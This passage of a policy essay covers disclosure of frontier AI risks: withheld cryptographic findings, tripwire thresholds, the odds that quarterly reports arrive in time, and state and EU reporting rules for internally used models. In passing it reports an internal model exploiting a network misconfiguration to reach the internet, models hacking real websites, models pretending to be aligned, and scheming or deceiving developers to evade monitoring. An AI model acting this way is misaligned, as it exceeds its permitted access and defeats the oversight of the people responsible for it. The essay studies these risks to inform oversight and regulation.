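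Withholding the methods was also right. The two companies were months away from protecting even their own systems, and the government is further behind. Matishak and Martin report that a June executive order gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish changing their encryption, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. Changing the encryption now doesn't protect messages they have already copied, so a published method could expose years of old secrets.

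Public disclosure went badly, more because of poor timing and coordination than because the companies withheld too much. Almost nothing in the December 5 statement seems like it would have been more dangerous to publish on December 2. Publishing it then would have told people which standards were still safe and who had made the discoveries. Without it, Sabin writes, prominent executives and influencers spread their own alarming interpretations. By Saturday, *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) was quoting a US official reassuring people that they didn't have to hoard food.

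The companies also did not say whether the weaknesses affect elliptic curves, the branch of mathematics behind the signatures that prove who owns a bitcoin. This decision was much harder to judge. Bitcoin's owners probably wanted to know this more than anything else, but confirming that elliptic curves were affected could have started a far worse panic and shown attackers where to look. Ruling them out would also have helped attackers, because RSA and elliptic curves do most of this kind of work, so attackers would have had reason to suspect RSA. The companies' silence was defensible, but it left investors to guess.

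Anthropic had handled a less dangerous finding differently that same week. One of its unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards. The companies said on Saturday that this attack was unrelated to the other weaknesses. Anthropic showed the results to the government and a group of outside cryptographers, then published them on Monday, November 30. Independent experts read the work and soon concluded that the attack was not practical.

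Even in this case, a rumour that Anthropic had broken RSA spread from social media to local television before the papers came out, and the company stayed silent until the evening, according to Parekh (2026) in *The ‘AI Fear Arbitrage’, and Who Profits from the Panic*. Once outsiders had the papers, they could show that the rumour was wrong. They could not do this after the statement of December 5, because it gave them nothing to check.

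### The case for publishing nearly everything

Critics of differentiated disclosure can argue from this that experts outside the company can correct both exaggeration and complacency if they see the evidence. A confidential report gets neither correction unless the agency that receives it is very good. Secrecy also protects poor practice, because a company whose monitor often fails can say, just as a company with an excellent monitor can, that details would help attackers.

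Vague alarms can also benefit the companies that raise them. In a New York Times essay that Parekh describes, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argues that AI companies profit from these panics. On the Monday of the RSA rumour, Anthropic's chief executive called for more regulation of frontier AI, OpenAI echoed him and Anthropic's stock jumped, all before anyone outside could read the research. This sequence doesn't prove a motive, and Parekh is inclined to disagree with the essay's conclusion. But a company that publishes its evidence is much less vulnerable to the accusation.

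Secrecy also shifts power from citizens to officials. VandeHei writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them, "like a secret regulatory regime". He reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. He thinks this kind of cooperation is smart, and it may be, but voters cannot judge decisions they have never heard of, and neither can a company that suspects officials of treating a rival more gently.

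Investors may be the worst off. The government gets the technical details and the public gets a safety summary, but the company decides how much to tell investors about the effect on the business. Executives at other companies may also have had private briefings. US rules on selective disclosure limit some advantages of this kind, but traders guessing on December 3 were at a disadvantage to anyone who knew which algorithms were weak.

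Secrets of this kind may not last. Two companies found the weaknesses separately, so a third could find them too. Anthropic and OpenAI conceded this when they wrote that American laboratories "are not the only research labs". If an adversary will soon have the method anyway, secrecy mostly keeps it from people who could help defend against it.

The best argument for withholding is that a company can release more later if it withholds too much, but it cannot take back a working attack once it has published it. Secrecy is also useful even if it is temporary, as long as it lasts until most important systems have moved to new encryption.

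Companies also speak more frankly in confidence. Anthropic and OpenAI might have told the NSA much less in the summer if everything they said had been going straight into a public report. This can't be tested, and companies have an obvious interest in claiming it, but it fits how organisations usually behave. People will seldom admit a near miss if the first reader is a journalist or a competitor. Kolt and colleagues note that aviation and healthcare have long-standing reporting practices, and they want the same habit of admitting mistakes and near misses in AI.

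These replies are convincing for attack methods, details of safeguards and training recipes, but much weaker for totals, rates, dates and decisions. The public could better judge the people in charge if it knew how many incidents there had been, when a company told the government about a danger, and that officials had asked for a pause, and this information would help an attacker little. The exact dates of the cryptographic discoveries are a borderline case, because they might show a rival how quickly a model of a given strength could find the weaknesses. The month in which each company first told the government would reveal less, and would let the public check the claim that they reported "promptly".

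So a reasonable default is to publish and make the company justify each exception. A public list should include every withheld item, with a general reason and a date for reviewing the decision. The independent experts in Kolt and colleagues' scheme could read the full file on the public's behalf and say whether the summary is fair. Anthropic's lattice research had reviewers of roughly this kind before publication. The joint statement on the more serious weaknesses named no outside expert who had checked its claim that the public faced no immediate threat.

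## Setting the triggers that make disclosure an early warning

A report on a dangerous model works as a warning only if it reaches someone who still has time to act. Companies and governments can plan for this with tripwires, thresholds fixed in advance. A developer that crosses one must report it, and the crossing should trigger a specified response.

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) uses "tripwire" to mean an ability that would call for strong and possibly costly safeguards. Tripwires are the first half of an "if-then commitment", in which a company promises that if a model gains a certain ability, it will have certain protections in place or else delay development or release. Karnofsky sketched six such abilities, including guiding a non-expert through making a chemical or biological weapon, greatly speeding up the discovery of valuable software flaws,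 and automating AI research. He did not address enforcement or transparency. A company could keep such a commitment without outsiders ever learning that a model had crossed a tripwire. A duty to report crossings lets outsiders respond too.

### The five links of a tripwire

A tripwire needs a measurable threshold, a test that detects when a model crosses it, a duty to report the crossing, a recipient able to act, and a response agreed beforehand. Suppose the makers of Heron, the invented model from the one-page report above, had promised to act if an internal model ever found more than 30% of the planted flaws in their hacking test. They would tell the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) within 14 days, and would give the model no new permissions until a second team had repeated the test. Heron found 38%, so it would have set off the tripwire. Each part of this arrangement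 can fail.

Many thresholds are too vague to measure. Karnofsky pointed to an early OpenAI policy that depended on whether a model gave "meaningfully improved assistance" to someone making a weapon, a phrase that two honest testers could apply differently. Precise thresholds have a drawback too. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere. Participants warned that the more precise a red line is, the less closely it tracks the danger behind it. Heron's 30% threshold, for example, is easy to check, but a model that scores 29% may still be dangerous.

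A model that fails an easy test is probably harmless, but one that passes may still be far from dangerous. Karnofsky therefore proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that are practical to run, such as having a model guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a biological weapon. If a model does well on such a test, there is no practical way left to show that it lacks the dangerous ability, and the company should assume the model has it. Testers can also fail to get a model's best performance. In a history of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that some early tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

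A duty to report is weak if the company decides when the reporting period starts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to publishing an analysis within 30 days of "determining" that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than any model it has publicly analysed. For Claude Mythos Preview, a 30-day limit would have informed the public at most twelve days sooner, and no sooner if the company had taken two weeks to decide. Counting the 30 days from the test result would leave less room for delay.

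The recipient of a disclosure may have no power to act on it. Under OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal law, CAISI would test the strongest models before release but could not block it. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without waiting for the results. In a commentary with the same title, Khan (2026) points out that the deadline rule would bind companies least when CAISI was busiest.

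Khan also argues that detection without a defined consequence does not bind anyone. Companies sometimes respond without one. Lorica writes that in September 2026 an internal OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration to get limited internet access, and that OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards. But OpenAI chose that response after the event. A company that agrees on its response beforehand doesn't have to weigh a pause against a launch date in the middle of an emergency. For an unreleased model, the response should include better security because, as Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains, anyone who holds a model's weights may be able to undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests.

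### What should set off a report

A capability threshold is only one possible trigger. The table compares it with four others.

| Trigger | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Release to customers | Everyone can see when it happens | Internal use has already begun, and some models never reach customers |
| Fixed date | Simple to enforce and hard to dodge | A short period of internal use can fall between two dates |
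| Capability threshold | It targets a danger that people named in advance | It depends on the test and misses dangers nobody thought of |
| Change that invalidates the safety case | It covers weaker safeguards as well as stronger models | The company judges its own argument |
| Incident | It provides concrete evidence of a problem | The harm may be done, and the company has to notice it |

Release is a poor trigger for disclosing internal risks, because they begin before a company releases a model and exist even if it never does. It is still the most convenient trigger, because companies already test their models and publish system cards at that point.

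Tying reports to release probably also makes them worse. Companies are in a hurry to launch, so staff will rush anything that blocks a launch. Any deadline can have this effect, though. Anthropic once finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. People who report only at release may also come to believe that the danger starts there. And if release brings extra duties, a company has one more reason not to release its best model.

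Requiring the report before internal use begins would fix the timing but worsen the rush. The rule would be hard to apply, because a company may try many variants of a model and have no clear first day of use. Companies would also resist it because they would have to reveal unannounced products.

Defenders of release-based rules have some good replies. Release is the only event on the list that outsiders can date without the company's help. It also creates new risks, because far more people can then misuse the model. And a late report does little harm if progress is gradual and safeguards are stronger than the current model requires. If a company's safeguards would be good enough for the model it expects to have in six months, officials can still learn roughly what they need to know about the next model from the report on the last one.

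That last reply is the most important. Mythos Preview is a counterexample, because Anthropic's latest public risk report covered only significantly weaker models. The problem will get worse if AI speeds up research. OpenAI concedes that evaluations triggered by deployment may not give governments enough visibility, and it would add periodic assessments that cover internal use. Developers should keep reporting at release to cover the risks of release, but those shouldn't be the only reports.

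Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report whenever their use of internal models changes significantly, or every 90 days, whichever is sooner. They reason that a fixed schedule is easier to enforce and verify, while reports prompted by changes are more informative but depend on the company to monitor itself. Under the combined rule, a company that overlooks a change or chooses not to disclose it must still report within 90 days.

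The weak point is the phrase "significant change", which they leave for others to define more exactly. They point to a decision procedure from Delaney and colleagues. The developer first asks whether an internal system is riskier than anything it has released, because the system is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained with a new method that makes misalignment harder to rule out. If so, the developer checks whether its last safety case still holds. A rise in the model's means, motive or opportunity to do harm would invalidate the safety case, as would a serious incident that nobody foresaw. If the safety case no longer holds, the developer has 14 days to send an update. Adding one tool or rewording a prompt doesn't count by itself, but the quarterly report covers small changes that add up. Under this procedure, a report on Mythos Preview could have been due on March 10, four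 weeks before the announcement.

Unless a developer says in advance what would invalidate its safety case, deciding whether the case still holds is a matter of judgement. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the ability to scheme, or secretly work against its developers. The argument relied on the model lacking certain abilities, and the reviewers' basic worry was that the company would be actively building some of them because they also make a better product. The reviewers wanted the safety case to state how long it should remain valid and which observed behaviours would invalidate it, so that those behaviours could serve as tripwires.

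Reportable incidents must be defined just as carefully. Khan writes that a reporting duty requires a threshold, a deadline, a named recipient and confidentiality rules. In 2022, the United States passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, but four years later it still hadn't settled which incidents were reportable. State and EU rules on AI already set deadlines, in days, for companies to report serious incidents, but a deadline is little use if nobody notices the incident when it happens, as when Anthropic's models hacked real websites.

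### How often a quarterly report arrives in time

Mythos Preview spent 42 days in internal use before its announcement. If a company must report every 90 days, and a model's 42-day internal-only period is equally likely to start at any point in that cycle, the chance that a reporting date falls inside the period is 42 divided by 90, or about 47%.

The company also needs time to write the report. A report filed 30 days after the reporting date arrives before release only if that date falls in the first 12 days of internal use. The chance of that is 12 divided by 90, or about 13%. Even then, the report arrives an average of only six days before release.

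In general, the chance is the length of the internal-only period minus the filing time, divided by the interval between reports. (A negative result means no chance, and a result above one means certainty.) The table applies this formula to internal-only periods of three lengths. Delaney and colleagues note that outside testers had three weeks with GPT-5 before its release, though the company may have used it internally for longer. GPT-4 had about six months.

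| Internal-only period | A reporting date falls inside it | Report arrives before release if filed after 10 days | Report arrives before release if filed after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days | 23% | 12% | 0% |
| 42 days | 47% | 36% | 13% |
| 180 days | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For a 42-day period, cutting the filing time from 30 days to 10 nearly triples the chance of a timely report. Moving to monthly reports while keeping the 30-day filing time would raise the chance to 40%, only slightly higher than with faster filing, and would require three times as many reports. So a regulator who wants earlier warning should probably ask for shorter and faster reports before asking for more frequent ones.

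A report prompted by a change is much more likely to arrive within the 42 days than one due on a fixed date. With a 14-day deadline, it would always arrive in time if the company recognised the change in the first 28 days. Fixed-date reports are most useful for models that a company never releases or would not otherwise think to mention. With reports every 90 days and 30 days to file, officials would hear about such a model after 75 days on average, and after 120 at the latest.

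### What to do when most alarms are false

Even a fairly accurate test will produce mostly false alarms if dangerous crossings are rare. Suppose that 2% of quarters contain one, and that the test catches 90% of them but also fires in 5% of the other quarters. Over 1,000 quarters, the test would catch 18 of the 20 dangerous crossings and fire in 49 of the 980 harmless quarters. Of the 67 alarms, 18 would be real, or about 27%.

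When an alarm raises the estimated chance of danger from 2% to 27%, the risk is far too high to ignore. It justifies steps that are quick, cheap and easy to reverse: a confidential report within days, a freeze on new permissions and wider access, closer monitoring, and a repeat of the test by people who didn't run the first one. But a 27% chance doesn't justify shutting down a project or frightening the public. Officials who did that would be wrong nearly three times out of four, and companies would soon look for ways to avoid running the test.

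A rough calculation shows how much such a freeze might be worth. One of Karnofsky's criteria for a tripwire was a real possibility of damage above $100 billion. If a true crossing carried a 1% chance of a $100 billion catastrophe, the expected loss per alarm would be about $270 million. A two-week freeze that halved the risk would be worth up to $135 million. The 1% is a guess, and both estimates are proportional to it.

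If a repeat test also raised an alarm, had the same error rates as the first test and made its mistakes independently, the chance that the danger was real would rise to about 87%. That would justify expensive measures, such as halting the model's use and bringing in government experts. Independence is an optimistic assumption, though, because two teams that use similar questions are likely to make similar mistakes. The second test should therefore approach the problem differently.

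The burden on government would be modest. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States, which makes 20 company-quarters a year. At the same rates, officials would see about one false alarm a year and a real alarm about every three years. Adding tripwires would increase the number of false alarms. If each company ran separate tests for all six of Karnofsky's abilities, and each test misfired 5% of the time, a company would have about a 26% chance of at least one false alarm even in a harmless quarter.

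### A threshold for self-improving AI

These calculations assume that everyone agrees on what counts as crossing a threshold. There is no agreed definition of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same. Yet 20 of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks.

Lorica distinguishes an AI system that makes one bounded improvement from one that improves the process for finding further improvements. The distinction is sensible, but a single coding agent could arguably do both. Khan argues that a duty to monitor something cannot bind anyone if nobody can measure it. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop the measurements with the companies, which worries Khan because whoever sets the benchmark also decides what counts as dangerous.

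Anthropic's policy sets one of the more exact thresholds. The company will consider it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. It will also consider it crossed if it sees or expects AI progress at double the baseline rate and automation is a plausible cause. The baseline is the fastest rate Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

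In the policy's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling that rate would fit two years' progress into one, for an 81-fold gain. Over a single quarter, the gain would be threefold instead of about 1.7-fold. One unusually good model could produce the same gap, so a company might need several quarters to be sure that the rate had doubled, and the acceleration would continue while it waited. Anthropic can declare the threshold crossed earlier, but it would then be relying on its own forecast.

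Regulators can set triggers before they settle the definition. They could choose simpler signs, such as a fall in the share of training code that people review. Another, suggested by one of the researchers in Field and colleagues' study, is the first time an AI system finishes a 40-hour research project alone. Anthropic already uses a sign of this kind, since its regular risk reports must cover any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Lorica likewise finds it more practical to make companies test internal models before using them to build successors, though he asks who would set the criteria.

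### Moving the line

A company has a reason not to notice or declare that it has crossed a threshold if the required response is expensive. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that this was one of Anthropic's own arguments for rewriting its policy in February 2026. Under the old policy, a crossing could have forced the company to adopt very costly protections or even to pause.

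It can be hard to tell whether a company is revising a threshold honestly or gaming it. For example, Anthropic had promised that once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, the company would publish a case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. On February 10, 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and too subjective. Two weeks later, its new policy dropped the threshold and kept only a much higher one.

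The timing looks bad, but Anthropic has a reasonable defence. It had already promised sabotage risk reports for all models clearly stronger than Opus 4.5, whether or not they crossed the threshold, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 that same day. It also explained the rewrite openly. Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy, especially the loss of the promise to pause, but came to think that honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. The old promise had an escape clause anyway, and Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that readers could easily have thought it more binding than it was.

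Without the burdensome response, Anthropic has less reason to hide that it has crossed the tripwire, but crossing it also prompts less action. Two thresholds would work better. Crossing the lower threshold would require only a confidential report, so a company would lose little by admitting it. The burdensome response would apply at the higher threshold, when officials would already be watching. Anthropic's policy similarly says that earlier, more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements may be sensible.

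Companies will still need to revise their thresholds. Anthropic put out five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026, and at least one change fixed an ambiguity about whether "doubling" referred to AI progress or to researchers' productivity. A developer that changes a threshold could report against both the old and new versions for a year, so that it couldn't avoid reporting a crossing by rewriting the threshold.

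People also disagree about what to do when a threshold turns out to be in the wrong place. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that AI models have now done, or nearly done, everything that a cautious person in 2020 would have listed as a reason to stop, such as pretending to be aligned. It concludes that companies should honour the promises they would have made then. One of the researchers in Field and colleagues' study drew the opposite lesson, that an ability which sounds alarming in advance may turn out to be "not that big of a deal". Either could be right about a particular ability. But a company that has just crossed a threshold is a poor judge of whether it mattered, so an outsider should review the decision.

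### When a warning speeds up rivals

Charnock and colleagues warned that disclosure could intensify a race, but they consider the risk minimal. OpenAI, by contrast, sees a danger that competitive pressure could grow without shared measurements and transparency about self-improvement. Neither offers much evidence, and the effect of disclosure probably depends on what rivals already believe. An honest report should calm rivals who overestimate a company's progress, but it will make those who underestimate it hurry.

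A tripwire is more likely to have the second effect, because it fires after a sudden increase. Telling the public later than the government helps, but if a company publishes a "no crossing" notice every quarter and then skips one, people will guess why. Public notices should therefore come out after the same delay, perhaps one quarter, whether or not there was a crossing.

Companies may also need to know whether their rivals have crossed a trigger before they can slow down. Anthropic promises to delay development of a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build one. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic will rarely have the evidence it needs if rivals keep their progress secret. An agency that received every developer's reports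 could tell a company whether its rivals were close to building such a model, without revealing their methods.

### A securities filing as a tripwire

An SEC filing has some qualities that a good warning needs. It is public and dated, and the company's lawyers review it closely because the company can be liable if it misleads investors.

Securities disclosure rules lack most of the other parts of an early-warning system. They require companies to disclose facts that are material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider them important, and no test of a model can measure that. A dangerous ability could even be good news for shareholders. If a company announced that its models could replace its researchers, its share price might well rise, giving it more money to speed up development. The SEC can punish a misleading statement, but it has no power to restrict what a model does inside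 a company.

Filings are also slow. Large listed companies have traditionally had 40 days after the end of a quarter to file their quarterly report. If a model is used only internally for 42 days before release, a report filed at the deadline would arrive before release only if internal use began in the last two days of the 90-day quarter, a chance of about 2%. An 8-K, the form for prompt notice of certain events, is due within four business days. It would solve most of the timing problem, but only if a rule listed the crossing as one of those events.

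Vagueness may be the bigger problem. A company can write that its models "could" behave in unexpected ways before any incident and repeat the sentence after one, so readers can't tell a warning from a routine caution. More detail would help them, but a public filing can't safely contain much.

A filing is therefore a poor primary warning but could be a useful backup. Suppose a company tells CAISI that no internal model has crossed a threshold, then adds a paragraph to its next filing about the risks of AI systems that do research on their own. An official who compared the two would have good reason to call the company.

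## Reporting to governments under present laws and pending bills

Congress has not passed a law on reporting the risks of frontier AI models, so a US developer's duties come mainly from the states and the European Union. California's law is in force, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. The EU has the most detailed reporting rules, but lawyers disagree about whether they apply to a model used only inside the company.

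### Which developers have to report

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025; reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general AI model using more than 10^26 calculations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Both definitions apply whether or not the developer has released a model. New York uses the same two thresholds.

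The count of calculations includes later training. If the developer of a hypothetical model, Heron, used 0.9 × 10^26 calculations to train the model it sells and another 0.2 × 10^26 to turn that model into Heron, only Heron is a frontier model.

The revenue test works poorly for unreleased models, because a company that sells nothing has no revenue. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post on a federal bill, mentions the start-up SSI (Safe Superintelligence), which was worth $32 billion when its website had about 320 words. A company like that could build an extremely capable internal model without having to report on it regularly to California, because the most important duties apply only to large developers.

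### What California requires

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

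The framework has to cover both internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight, and the security of unreleased weights. The company must review it every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. A framework describes procedures, so it need not mention any particular model, and the public could read all of it without learning that Heron exists. The company breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework.

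The second duty directly concerns internal models. Every three months, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It can choose another reasonable schedule by telling the Office in writing. SB 53 doesn't specify what an assessment must contain or how often the developer must make one. The framework partly makes up for this, because the developer must describe in it how it assesses internal risks and then follow that description.

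All frontier developers, large or not, must also report critical safety incidents to the Office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, which may be the police rather than the Office. There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, tampers with or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
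- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk (this doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it)

Only the last of these can give a warning before anyone is harmed. If a foreign state copied Heron's weights, the company would not have to report an incident unless someone was hurt as a result.

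SB 53 also requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it makes a new model available to a third party, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. One critic argues that Anthropic's partners had access to Claude Mythos Preview before its system card came out on April 7. If they did, whether the card was late under California law would depend on whether the partners were mainly using the model or evaluating it.

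A large developer that breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue to collect the penalty. The same maximum applies to materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. A company that skipped all four quarterly summaries in a year would risk up to $4 million in penalties, which is 0.8% of revenue for the smallest company that has to send them. Smaller frontier developers have to report incidents but face no penalty under SB 53 if they don't.

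SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, so a contract requiring secrecy about an unreleased model might keep that model out of the quarterly summaries.

### What New York adds in 2027

On March 27, 2026, New York's governor signed amendments that brought the state's RAISE Act close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the quarterly summaries of internal risk as matching California's. However, the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a company to get the regulator's agreement if it wants a different schedule for the summaries, while California lets a company set any reasonable schedule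 itself.

That regulator is a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but gives no separate date for the first summary. On the standard schedule, that summary would be due around the end of March.

Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of deciding that it has happened or of learning enough to reasonably believe it has, a much shorter deadline than California's. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's, and so is the definition of an incident, which means the theft of Heron's weights would still go unreported if nobody was hurt. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

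A large developer must also register with the office before it develops or operates a frontier model in New York. It must name its major owners, pay a share of the office's costs and renew its registration every two years. The penalty for not registering is $1,000 a day.

The act covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. Popular products nearly always meet this condition, but unreleased models may not. If everyone who works on Heron and all the computers it runs on are in California, the act doesn't require the company to report anything about it to New York. Giving one engineer in a Manhattan office access to Heron would probably bring it under the act.

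New York's biggest advantage is that the office can write rules, including ones that require more reporting. It could specify what a quarterly summary must contain without waiting for the legislature.

### Whether EU law applies to a model nobody can buy

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, and a code of practice explains how developers can comply. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), METR's guide for AI company staff, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the code's safety chapter. Meta declined to sign and must show by other means that it complies with the Act. The strictest rules start with models trained with 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold.

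Signatories to the code write a safety framework and send the European AI Office a Model Report on each covered model. Measure 7.1 would make that report very informative about internal models. Under it, the company describes the model's capabilities and how it has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. This is close to the information sought in the American proposals for reporting on AI research automation.

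Measure 9.3 sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident. The company has two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The theft of model weights counts as a cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt. Kodama and Chen add that signatories must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then send a final report within 60 days.

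The European Commission's power to enforce these rules was due to begin in August 2026. Under the AI Act, it can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million.

This matters for Heron only if the AI Act applies to it. Apollo Research's legal analysis, *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), sets out an argument that it does, starting with AI systems rather than models. The act applies to a provider that puts an AI system "into service", which includes supplying it for the provider's own use. A model with tools and permissions to work inside a company is plausibly an AI system.

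For general-purpose models, though, the act refers only to placing them on the market. Its definition also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. In response, Apollo Research cites Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the act's preamble. Under that recital, a provider's own model should count as placed on the market when the provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service.

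A company could reasonably object, because recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties by themselves. The same recital also makes an exception for models used in "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. Whether the exception applies depends on how the model is used. It is hard to call a model inessential if it writes training code for the company's next commercial model, so Apollo Research's reading seems stronger for a heavily used model like Mythos Preview than for an experimental model that few people use.

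Apollo Research also considers an exception for models developed and used solely for scientific research. It thinks the exception is narrow and would not cover research aimed at building products. But it still calls the overall question open, which is the safest description until the Commission or a court settles it. Location could matter too, because the act is less likely to cover a model if neither the model nor its output is used in the EU.

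### State laws beyond California and New York

According to *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026), Connecticut's S.B. 5 requires large frontier developers to give their officers and directors a quarterly summary of anonymised internal reports of catastrophic risk. Although the summary stays inside the company, it could help the public, because directors who have read about a danger cannot easily claim later that nobody told them. California similarly requires large developers to let safety staff raise concerns anonymously and to share those concerns, and the company's responses, with officers and directors at least quarterly.

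Illinois may also have a frontier safety statute, as California and New York do. Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026) cites a document from US Representative Lori Trahan's office that mentions statutes in all three states. A developer with staff in Illinois should check what the statute there requires.

The table lists the main duties. The last column shows whether each applies to a model that only the company's own staff can use.

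| Duty | Law | Who receives it | When | Unreleased model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk framework | California; New York from 2027 | The public | Yearly review; material changes within 30 days | Yes, but it need not name the model |
| Summary of internal-use risk | California | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or the company's own reasonable schedule | Yes |
| Summary of internal-use risk | New York from 2027 | Department of Financial Services | Every three months, or an agreed schedule | Yes, if there is a link to New York |
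| Critical safety incident | California | Office of Emergency Services, or another authority if danger is imminent | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Yes |
| Critical safety incident | New York from 2027 | Department of Financial Services, or another authority if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Yes, if there is a link to New York |
| Registration | New York from 2027 | Department of Financial Services | Before work on a frontier model in the state, then every two years | Yes, but it identifies the company, not the model |
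| Transparency report | California; New York from 2027 | The public | By the day of release | No |
| Model Report | EU code, Commitment 7 | AI Office | By the time the model is on the market | Disputed |
| Serious incident | EU code, Measure 9.3 | AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Yes, if the AI Act covers the model |
| Summary of staff reports | Connecticut | The company's officers and directors | Every quarter | Yes, if staff raise concerns about it |

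### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared the California, New York and EU rules with a federal bill from 2025. They found three gaps and traced them to how governments regulate ordinary products. Product rules assume that a company finishes developing something before selling it, but an internal model may be doing valuable work while it is still changing.

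The state laws require a company's framework to explain how it reviews risks before deciding to use a model "extensively" internally, but neither law defines "extensively". Anthropic held a 24-hour review before opening Mythos Preview to widespread use by staff, which is a natural place to draw the line. But another company could start with ten researchers and add a team every few days without ever deciding to use the model extensively.

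The quarterly summaries cover assessments of risk from any internal use, so Kwon and Casper overstate the problem when they treat "extensive" use as the threshold for the states' duties on internal use. If the company with ten researchers assesses the risk of their work, it has to send California a summary. The bigger loophole is that a company may not have made an assessment worth summarising.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 federal bill, would require developers to give the Department of Energy code, training data and weights on request. Its main penalty is a ban on deploying a model without complying. In the bill, "deploy" means releasing the model outside the company, so the ban would not affect a company that never planned to release its model.

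**One-time checks on a changing model.** Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then changes every day in February by training it on new data or connecting it to new tools. By March it may be far more capable, though no single change was large enough to report.

Suppose Heron's developer makes 40 changes between two quarterly summaries, and each improves its score on an ability test by 2%. The score ends up about 2.2 times as high. If the framework requires a new assessment only when a single change adds at least 10%, none of the 40 triggers one. If the company instead had to compare each version with the last one it assessed, the fifth change would trigger a new assessment. New York could adopt a rule like this, and a company could write it into its own framework today.

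The EU code comes closer to solving the problem because it requires companies to update a Model Report when a model's capabilities change materially, for example because it gets new tools or more computing power. But the company decides what is material, so it can still treat each change as too small to require an update.

Because an unreleased model has no outside users, regulators know only what the company sends them. For example, New York's register would have shown officials that Anthropic builds frontier models, but not that one of them was Model 2, the unreleased model in Anthropic's August risk report. California has no register. If a company with three internal models sent a summary covering only two, the summary could look complete, and officials would probably learn of the third only if an employee told them.

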